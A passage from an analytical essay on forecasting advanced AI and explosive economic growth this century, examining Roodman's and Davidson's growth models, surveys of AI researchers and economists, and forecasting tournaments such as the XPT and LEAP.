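| DeLong's figures from 10,000 BC, ending in 2000 | 2022 |

Most of these dates are close together, but the fit to data ending in 2000 gives 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved the forecast to 2047, so the predicted date receded almost as fast as time passed. With DeLong's figures, the predicted date has already passed. The version of the paper that Roodman posted in May 2026 is still dated June 2020, uses data up to 2019 and gives a median of 2047, so it doesn't show whether the date has receded further.

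The forecast date moves later because Roodman's equation treats a shortfall in growth as bad luck that doesn't affect later years. Davidson calculated that the equation's median growth rate for 2019 was 7.1 percent, more than double the actual rate. The equation therefore implies that growth will return to the higher rate at once. The simple formula gives a date around 2045 at 7.1 percent growth, close to Roodman's answer, and around 2080 at the actual 3 percent.

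Davidson built a rough alternative that starts from actual growth. He divided history into periods in which output rose by 60 percent, calculated the change in growth rate between successive periods, and drew future changes at random from that list, favouring recent ones. In his data, growth had become about 40 percent faster, on average, each time output doubled. This method delays the median date for 30 percent growth from the 2040s to 2093, and leaves a 15 percent chance that growth never reaches that rate. Davidson thinks the method overcorrects, since growth might return part of the way to the older trend. He did not account for the fall in fertility, which would push the date back further.

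### How well the curve fits

In Roodman's preferred version, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, an impressive fit for an equation with only four parameters. But he had fitted the equation to the same data, so he also ran a harder test, forecasting output at each date from earlier figures alone.

Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations based on earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those simulations used data from the early Industrial Revolution. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than in most simulations. If growth varied randomly around one curve, the high and low results would be mixed together. Roodman concluded that the nineteenth century probably broke with earlier history, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his equation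 implies.

The equation also does badly over longer periods. When Roodman fitted it to a million years of data, it gave early humans a 98 percent chance of never achieving lasting growth. We may have been lucky, but he also suggests that the equation is too simple, because it cannot represent the balance between population and food, and the invention of language probably changed how growth works.

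Roodman doesn't think that output will become infinite in 2047 or at any other time. In his model, each tiny improvement spreads around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. The rate of investment also stays fixed, although people would respond to such extraordinary changes, and the model leaves out the limited supply of energy and natural resources. When he extended a more detailed simulation to include resources that economic activity depletes, output shot up as before and then collapsed to almost nothing.

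He takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse, with AI as the most plausible cause of a surge. This reading is sensible, but it makes the result much less useful for estimating a probability, because we can't work out how likely a surge or a collapse is by 2100 from an equation that doesn't distinguish between them.

### Garfinkel's objection to the early data

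In his essay on whether economic history points toward a singularity, Ben Garfinkel argues that the data before modern times are too poor to show that growth was speeding up steadily. The economy grows much faster now than it did in 10,000 BC, but growth could have stayed slow until about 1500 and then risen once, over several centuries, to its modern rate. Garfinkel also cites radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions. He thinks it quite possible that growth before each revolution followed no neat pattern.

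Roodman's own description of his data supports much of this. The standard margin of error for population is about 100 percent either way in 10,000 BC and 75 percent in AD 1. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures he uses, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Income figures are even scarcer, so for many early dates Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land.

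Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused on whether *b* equals 1, as Kremer had found, even though any positive *b* leads to infinity. He also objected to comparing curves by eye. Any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form, so a fair comparison requires a stated rule for the errors, and almost nobody except Kremer had provided one. Roodman agreed, however, that growth may have accelerated in bursts, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the bursts are over.

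His check of raising or lowering the early figures doesn't address Garfinkel's doubt, which is about the shape of the curve. The check moves the whole early series in the same direction, so a smooth curve stays smooth. The data are too uncertain to establish its true shape. The failed forecasts for the nineteenth century also support Garfinkel.

Whether growth has followed a smooth curve or come in bursts affects the probability of a singularity by 2100. Continuing the smooth curve makes an explosion this century nearly certain, while a history with one or two bursts allows for another but doesn't make it likely. Hanson's growth modes show that a forecaster can reject the smooth curve and still expect a great acceleration.

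### How the feedback broke, and what might restore it

Davidson begins his report with two growth records that support different forecasts. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. If that continues, the world economy will keep growing at a few percent a year or less. In the longer record, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took over six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a simple extrapolation puts the next, to 30 percent a year, within decades.

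Most economists who make long-range forecasts use only the first record. Some of their statistical models assume that growth varies around a fixed average of about 2 percent, which puts growth of 30 percent more than 25 standard deviations away. Such a model isn't evidence against explosive growth, because its result would be nearly the same even if earlier growth had been accelerating for thousands of years.

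Davidson explains both records with Kremer's cycle. Until about 1880, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of increasing the population, so growth stopped accelerating.

On this account, growth has stayed steady since then because the number of researchers has kept rising while ideas have become harder to find. Davidson assigns a probability of about 75 percent to theories in which population growth ultimately drives growth in income per person. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, so these theories imply that economic growth will slow too. Roodman is less sure. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income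 per person kept growing at about the same rate. If population growth had been driving income growth, the slowdown should eventually have shown up in incomes, although a growing share of people working in research could have hidden the effect for a while.

AI could restore the missing link between more output and more workers. Suppose a company sells robots that can do any job as well as a person for less money. People could then use extra output to build more robots, as they once used extra food to raise more children. Some of those robots would do research, and their ideas would raise output further. Davidson added such robots to a wide range of growth models, including ones designed to explain steady modern growth, and most of the models then produced accelerating growth.

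The robots wouldn't have to be perfect substitutes for people, but Davidson thinks AI would have to speed up automation across a very wide range of work, including research and putting new technology to use. In one influential model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. This part of the argument is an inside view, since it depends on what AI will be able to do. The long record of growth is evidence for the cycle, but we can't tell from it whether anyone will build the robots.

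### Diminishing returns

If ideas keep getting harder to find, the restored cycle might be too weak to accelerate growth. We can check this with Roodman's equations, using *φ* to measure how the yield of research changes as technology improves. If *φ* is zero, a given investment always adds the same amount of technology. If *φ* is −1, it adds half as much once technology has doubled.

Roodman estimated *φ* at about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015, so a doubling of technology cuts the yield to an eighth. Even with such steep diminishing returns, output in his example becomes infinite if people can use it to produce more of every input except natural resources. The same is true for any *φ* above −9.

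They could still delay it a great deal. Roodman derives the approximation *φ* = 2*b* − 1/(2*b*). His long-run *b* of 0.55 corresponds to a *φ* of about 0.2, which implies that ideas have not become harder to find over the past 12,000 years. But a *φ* of −3 corresponds to a *b* of only 0.15. With that *b*, the simple curve starting from 3 percent growth takes about 220 years to reach infinity instead of 61, and growth doesn't pass 30 percent until the twenty-third century.

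That rough calculation probably overstates the delay, because factories could build robots much faster than people raise children, so growth might jump well above 3 percent at the start. But it shows that forecasts for 2100 depend on whether future research yields resemble those of the last century or those of the last twelve thousand years. The data for the last century are far better. The finding by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts also supports the more pessimistic figure, at least while people do most of the research.

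Davidson considered whether growth had stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find, rather than because families became smaller. He concluded that the difficulty of finding ideas was probably not the cause, because in several models growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had continued to rise with output. This reasoning relies on the same class of models that produces explosive growth, so it is not an independent check.

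### Bottlenecks

Humans may keep doing some jobs even if machines can do nearly everything else. People may prefer a human carer, for example, or the law may require a human judge. Suppose that machines take over nine-tenths of all work, and that the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. If all the workers move to the remaining tenth, output can rise at most tenfold before those tasks limit further growth. At 30 percent a year, a tenfold rise takes about nine years, so an economy with such a bottleneck could grow explosively for a short period and then slow down. If machines took over only half of all work, output could at most double.

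Davidson thinks people might eventually automate the last tasks or reorganise work to do without them. He lists other possible bottlenecks, including regulation, mining and transport, experiments that take a fixed amount of time, and the time people need to adjust. He replies that any country that removed these bottlenecks would gain enormously. He also notes that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018, and that some businesses and many populations of bacteria grow by more than 30 percent a year.

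The comparisons with businesses and bacteria are weak. A growing business can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, but the world economy has no larger economy to draw on. Bacteria multiply that quickly only while they have plenty of food. China is a better example, but it grew mainly by adopting methods that richer countries had already developed, and its growth was still less than a third of Davidson's threshold. His best argument is that people have an incentive to remove obstacles, though this applies more to laws and habits than to the time it takes to build a mine.

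Another objection is that national statistics showed no sign that growth was about to accelerate. In 2021, Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would happen within about twenty years, but not as a reason to rule it out by 2100.

### Davidson's 30 percent

Davidson's figure of at least 10 percent for explosive growth this century is a lower limit. He assumes a chance of more than one in three that good enough AI would cause such growth if it arrived in time. His best guess, given in an appendix, is about 30 percent. For that estimate, he counts growth as explosive only if output per person grows by more than 30 percent a year for over ten years, starting before 2100.

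Davidson's report puts the chance of explosive growth at about 60 percent if advanced AI arrives. The 30 percent also allows for the possibility that it doesn't. The 60 percent is the product of an 80 percent chance that robots able to replace workers would tend to cause explosive growth and a 75 percent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would then prevent it. Davidson admits that he did very little research on bottlenecks, and says that he would have put the conditional chance nearer 75 percent if he had picked it directly.

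To get the overall figure, he puts the chance of good enough AI by 2080 at about 45 percent. He also allows a 2 percent chance of explosive growth without it, perhaps through computer simulations of human brains. The total is then

0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.28

which he rounds to 30 percent. He gives about 40 percent to growth slowing down, and says that on another day his figure for explosive growth might be as low as 15 percent or as high as 60.

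The 45 percent for AI comes mostly from an inside view. Davidson gave 70 percent of the weight to Cotra's forecast of when the computation for such AI will become affordable, which he adjusted downward, and 15 percent to a survey of AI researchers. The remaining 15 percent went to his own calculation, based on the decades of research without success, which put the chance of AGI by 2080 at about 15 percent. A forecaster who relied on that calculation alone and accepted the rest of Davidson's figures would put the probability of explosive growth this century at about 11 percent.

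## Surveys of AI researchers and economists

One of Davidson's inputs was a survey of AI researchers. Surveys are an odd kind of outside view, because most researchers presumably answer from an inside view of their field. A forecaster can use their answers without sharing that view or even knowing what it is, but she needs some idea of how far to trust such people and how they interpreted the question.

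### Researchers' dates since 2012

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most cited authors in AI. About 170 of some 550 people replied. Müller and Bostrom asked them by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Only 29 of the most cited authors replied, and their median year for a 50 percent chance was 2050, compared with 2040 for the AGI conference participants.

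AI Impacts began its own series in 2016, surveying everyone it could reach who had published at certain leading venues rather than these hand-picked groups. It also asked about a more demanding milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether automation is feasible, even if nobody has adopted it. Some respondents instead forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

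| Survey | Authors invited from | Replies analysed | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 venues | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 venues | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 6 venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 venues | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. The team then removed almost a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake.

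### From three answers to one curve

None of these respondents drew a curve or gave a probability for every year. Each gave three pairs of a date and a probability, for example 10 percent within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. AI Impacts turned each set of three into a continuous forecast by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. If *t* is the number of years after the survey, the chance that the event happens around time *t* is proportional to

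*t*^(*k* − 1) e^(−*t*/*θ*)

where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it in time. Let *F*(*t*) be the resulting chance that the event has happened by time *t*. For a respondent who gave the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, a computer chooses *k* and *θ* to make this sum as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

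AI Impacts then averages the fitted probabilities of all respondents for each year. The published date is the year when this average reaches 50 percent.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three, and fitting one distorts some answers. One person in the 2023 survey gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers put it at 99.98 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

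Adamczewski plotted respondents' individual probabilities that machines could do every occupation by 2100 and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. The average for that year is a little under 50 percent, but few respondents gave a probability near that, so the average mostly reflects the relative sizes of the two groups.

He preferred to use the median respondent for each year, although he had very low confidence that this was an improvement. When opinion is split this way into nearly equal camps, a few people changing sides could move the median from a very low probability to a very high one, while the average would barely move.

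Another common method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more influence to extreme answers. If two forecasters answer 1 and 10 percent, and the first then changes to 0.1 percent, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5 to 5.05 percent, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2 to 1.0 percent. The method fails when anyone answers exactly zero or 100 percent, as many respondents did.

In the 2023 survey, the average probability for every task reaches 50 percent in 2047 and 80 percent in 2110, so it is slightly under 80 percent by 2100. The average for every occupation doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843. Adamczewski also pooled the two questions with equal weight and took the median, which was 20 percent by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. This also puts the probability by 2100 just under 80 percent, but the middle half of respondents ranged from 25 to 100 percent for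 2103.

The latest survey gives a 50 percent chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2098, so the chance by 2100 is slightly above 50 percent. The chance that they will be able to do every task (HLMI) by 2100 can be roughly estimated from the 2023 curve, whose midpoint has since moved five years earlier. If the whole curve moved by five years, it now reaches 80 percent in 2105. If all the waiting times shrank in the same proportion as the wait for the midpoint, it reaches 80 percent in about 2089. Under both assumptions, the probability of HLMI by 2100 is close to 80 percent.

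That figure is conditional on science continuing without major negative disruption. Respondents were told to assume this before the HLMI questions, but not before the ones about occupations. The unconditional probability should be somewhat lower if a catastrophic war or a collapse of research is possible this century.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts assigns respondents at random to different versions of its questions. Some people name the year in which the event will have a given probability, and others give a probability for a given number of years ahead. The groups are large, so their opinions should be nearly the same. These are the median answers from 2023, before any fitting or averaging:

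| | Naming a year for a given probability | Giving a probability for a given year |
|---|---|---|
| **Every task** | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| **Every occupation** | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

When the question was about machines doing every task, asking for a probability instead of a year doubled the time to even odds, from 20 years to 40. The effect was larger for occupations, where people who named a year put even odds at 2093, while people who gave a probability put it at only 10 percent by 2073. If we treat the second group's three medians as one person's forecast and extend the yearly chance they imply, the probability by 2100 is about 17 percent. In the most optimistic cell of the table, the median was 90 percent by 2073. Surveys of the same population of researchers can therefore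 support almost any answer to whether machines will match people by 2100.

A similar gap appears for a single ordinary job, retail salesperson, so the vagueness of "every task" isn't the only reason. Respondents asked to give a probability for 2043 typically said 50 percent, but about 85 percent of those asked to name the year with a 50 percent chance chose 2043 or earlier.

The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to justify, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Yet the two dates were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in the latest survey, and Portfolio reports that the surveyors don't know why the difference is so large. One possible cause is that the occupation question follows a series of questions about particular jobs. Thinking about a surgeon or a truck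 driver may remind respondents of practical difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't. If so, the later date is the more considered one, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave the date for tasks or the date for occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

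In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined more loosely as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 percent said AGI already exists. The poll is small, but it shows how much of the disagreement over dates can come from the definition.

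### Who replies

Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded, and about 10 percent did in the next round. If people who expect AI soon are more likely to respond, the forecast dates will be too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists the over-representation of optimists among the known weaknesses of such surveys.

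Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts and has run all four rounds, answers this and other criticisms in the group's *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She cites an analysis suggesting that a survey with more than 20,000 invitations is likely to get a response rate of about 10 percent. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered $50 to attract people with no special interest in it. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only one in ten said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

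The team also compared respondents with people who had not replied. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part, but they made up only around a tenth of the population. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than other respondents. Correcting for their underrepresentation would make the forecast earlier.

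Grace's most persuasive check concerns the risk of extinction rather than the forecast dates. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or something similarly bad as everyone else, 5 percent. That is good evidence that the 5 percent didn't result from worried people being more likely to take the survey. It doesn't show whether enthusiasts made the forecast dates earlier, although the vague invitation and the low dropout rate make a large effect of that kind less likely.

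The latest survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. This probably biases the results in the opposite direction. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth scenarios than the company researchers. As with the AGI researchers in Armstrong's data, it is hard to tell whether the company researchers know more or are just more optimistic. Including more of them would probably make the forecast date earlier, but not clearly more accurate.

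### Expertise and changing answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that its respondents are experts in AI but have no known special skill at forecasting. Short-range forecasts can be checked sooner than forecasts of human-level AI, but a good short-range record may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. When Epoch AI scored predictions about AI progress in 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

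Grace accepts that the researchers' forecasts are inconsistent across versions of a question, and that they differ so widely that most individuals must be far from the truth. She argues that the group's combined judgement could still be better than that of its members, and that policymakers have to rely on somebody's guess. Combining forecasts improves on individual judgement only if individual errors tend to cancel out, which they won't if most researchers read the same news and react to it in the same way.

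Something like this may have happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In those fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The addition of four venues doesn't explain the shift, because respondents from the new venues and the original two gave similar answers.

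Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something important, so a large revision isn't a mistake in itself, but it does suggest that the 2022 dates were based on very little evidence. The date for tasks has now moved earlier three times in a row. This is weak evidence of a trend, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The date for occupations first moved later, from about 2136 to 2164, and then moved earlier.

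The probability for 2100 is more stable than the dates, at least for tasks. In every round, the date with even odds was at least 39 years before the end of the century, so the revisions have mostly shifted probability between dates before 2100. For occupations, the date with even odds has moved from well after 2100 to just before it.

### What economists expect

Economists' long-range forecasts are quite different. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, published by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus in 2018, experts forecast the growth of output per person up to 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth would average less than 5 percent.

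Someone could give that answer and still put a 9 percent chance on explosive growth. Davidson thinks the experts are unlikely to hold this view, because normal distributions fit their answers well and would put the chance of explosive growth far below 1 percent.

However, a limit on average growth doesn't rule out a short period of explosive growth. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year for seventy years and then by 30 percent a year for ten would average about 5 percent. If the explosive phase lasted only five years, the average over eighty years would be about 3.6 percent, well within the range that these experts considered likely. They might have ruled out such an ending if asked, but the question was about average growth.

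Davidson also cautions that the experts were not asked about explosive growth or any outcome they gave less than a 10 percent chance. He doubts that they specialised in forecasting this far ahead, since they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. Their preparation for the survey would also lead almost anyone to extrapolate twentieth-century growth. They saw growth figures for 1900 to 2000 and answered a warm-up question about recent American growth, but received no information about the acceleration over earlier millennia or how AI might restart it.

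*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is a newer survey that tests whether economists answer differently when they have to think about AI. Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), they were 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026.

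All respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as people are now.

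The economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent probability and the rapid one 14 percent, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* team. But their growth forecasts stayed close to past trends, because they expected slow adoption, an ageing population and possible shortages of infrastructure to limit growth, and because earlier technologies had affected the economy gradually. Even if the rapid scenario came true, they expected the economy to be growing by only 3.5 percent a year in 2050.

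This largely rules out the idea that economists forecast ordinary growth only because they weren't thinking about AI. It doesn't refute Davidson's other points, since the forecasts stop in 2050 and a typical forecast of 3.5 percent is compatible with a small chance of much faster growth. Karger and colleagues found that the economists considered a much wider range of outcomes plausible under the rapid scenario.

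Economists who model AI disagree even more. In the work that Karger and colleagues review, Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give explosive growth by 2100 roughly even odds if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

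### Why the two sets of answers clash

The AI researchers give an 80 percent chance of HLMI by 2100, while the economists give a chance of explosive growth below 1 percent. Together, these figures imply that if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2100, the chance of explosive growth this century would be less than about 1 in 80. With the researchers' lower figure for occupations, it would be less than 1 in 50. Sometimes the machines would arrive too late in the century to make a difference, and bottlenecks could often hold back growth when they arrived earlier, but such a low probability requires near certainty about how an unprecedented economy would behave.

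Some of the conflict arises because the two groups answered different questions. The AI researchers forecast what machines could do and were told to ignore adoption, whereas the economists forecast what the economy would produce. The economic effects may come decades after the capability. Machines can also do only most tasks in the rapid scenario, while HLMI requires that they can do all of them, and the remaining tasks could severely limit growth. An economist could therefore expect 3.5 percent growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario and, without contradiction, much faster growth once machines could do the remaining tasks.

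In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median near-term forecast was 2.5 percent growth a year in every group, including the employees of AI companies, and opinions varied more within the groups than between them. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys might therefore also have forecast modest growth if asked, and economists might have given early dates for HLMI.

Karger and colleagues also found that the disagreement about 2050 comes more from differing views on what very capable AI would do to the economy than from views on how fast AI will improve. A survey that covers only the date of HLMI does not measure that larger source of disagreement.

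## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and markets

Researchers who answer surveys gain nothing by being right, and they may forget a forecast for 2060 long before anyone can check it. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to improve on this by scoring forecasts and rewarding the most accurate forecasters. Participants also discuss the questions, write down their reasons, and revise their answers in response to good arguments or news.

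A good scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they actually believe. In the best-known rule, the Brier score, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between that number and the forecast, so lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

A forecaster's expected Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when the probability she reports, *q*, equals the probability she believes, *p*. If she believes an event is 70 percent likely, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70 percent and 0.30 if she reports 100 percent.

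Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, which mostly covered political and economic questions with near deadlines. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Both horizons are far shorter than the roughly 27,000 days left until the end of 2100.

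### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The Institute offered rewards for accuracy and prizes for good written arguments.

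One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had surveyed AI researchers with Vincent Müller, would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Forecasters who disagree about the definition of AGI can still agree on whether Bostrom has said it exists, and he can reject a system that passes a list of tests through a trick the test designers didn't foresee. But participants have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as progress in AI. He was born in 1973, so he is unlikely to be alive to judge in 2100, and the forecasts for that year are best read as guesses about whether AGI will exist by standards like his.

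Hadshar reports the median answers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The last three rows of the table come from a questionnaire that participants completed in the months after the tournament.

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
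| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much, by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| World output grows by over 15% in a year by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| World output grows by over 15% in a year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

The first three rows come from small groups. About 30 superforecasters and a dozen or so experts answered the Bostrom question, and only five of those experts worked on AI.

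The superforecasters' 74.8 percent also looks out of place in its column. Linear interpolation between their figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42 percent chance of Bostrom's verdict by 2070, yet they gave only 13 percent to AI that can replace human labour by then. Perhaps they expected Bostrom to accept a system that couldn't replace most workers. But AI Impacts got gaps this large just by rewording its questions, so wording may explain much of the difference.

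Some of the answers are contradictory. Growth of over 15 percent in some year before 2100 must be at least as likely as before 2070, but the superforecasters' median falls from 3.8 percent for 2070 to 3 percent for 2100, and the AI experts' falls from 15 to 5. These figures are therefore very rough. Even so, the superforecasters clearly thought such growth improbable, although the threshold is only half of Davidson's. They gave nearly the same answer (2.75 percent) during the tournament.

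The long horizon also weakens the incentives, since few participants will live to collect a prize for being right about 2100. For questions about years after 2030, the Institute instead used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and the most accurate predictions of others' forecasts scored highest. The hope is that careful people seeking the truth will tend to converge on it, so that a good guess about their answers is also a good guess about what will happen.

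Under reciprocal scoring, a participant can score well by knowing what the group believes, even if the group is wrong. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about 2100, but nobody knows yet whether it rewards accuracy over such a long period.

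The teams' written arguments mix inside and outside views. Those who expected AGI sooner cited recent progress and scaling laws, the regularities by which AI models improve as developers use more computation and data. Those who expected it later thought that new breakthroughs might be necessary, that training data might run out, or that war, recession or deliberate restraint might slow the work. They also cited the poor record of earlier AI predictions. (One more argument for delay was that we may live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI.)

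Other skilled forecasters gave different answers at about the same time. A separate panel of Good Judgment superforecasters put AGI at 12 percent by 2043, 40 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of AGI*. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 31 percent by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100. The groups used different definitions. Samotsvety's figure for 2030 is 31 times the tournament superforecasters' figure, but the two groups' figures for 2100 are only about 6 points apart.

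### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people in monthly waves to track how their opinions change, as a single tournament can't. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed the first forecasts of the panel's 339 experts and found that about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so a reader who knew which expert to trust would still face a wide range of outcomes.

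In April and May 2026, the Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as the professional. This definition is stricter than Davidson's on quality but looser on cost.

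The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80 percent among both experts and superforecasters. If the event happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

Those dates assume that the panel agrees this century, an outcome given an 80 percent chance. Multiplying by that 80 percent puts the experts' probability of AGI at roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median probability and the median dates may come from different people. The same arithmetic puts superforecasters' current probability at about 40 percent by 2047. In 2022 they gave a 20.5 percent chance of Bostrom's verdict by 2050. The questions and many of the people are different,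 but superforecasters now seem to expect AGI a good deal earlier in the century, while their probability of AGI by 2100 has risen only slightly.

Replacing one judge with a panel makes the result depend less on one person's opinions, but forecasters still have to predict a vote. In LEAP's first wave, the Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", so her answer of 25 percent would not be her probability of rapid progress. After readers pointed out the error, the Institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. For the AGI question, forecasters estimate the probability of a majority, which avoids this confusion.

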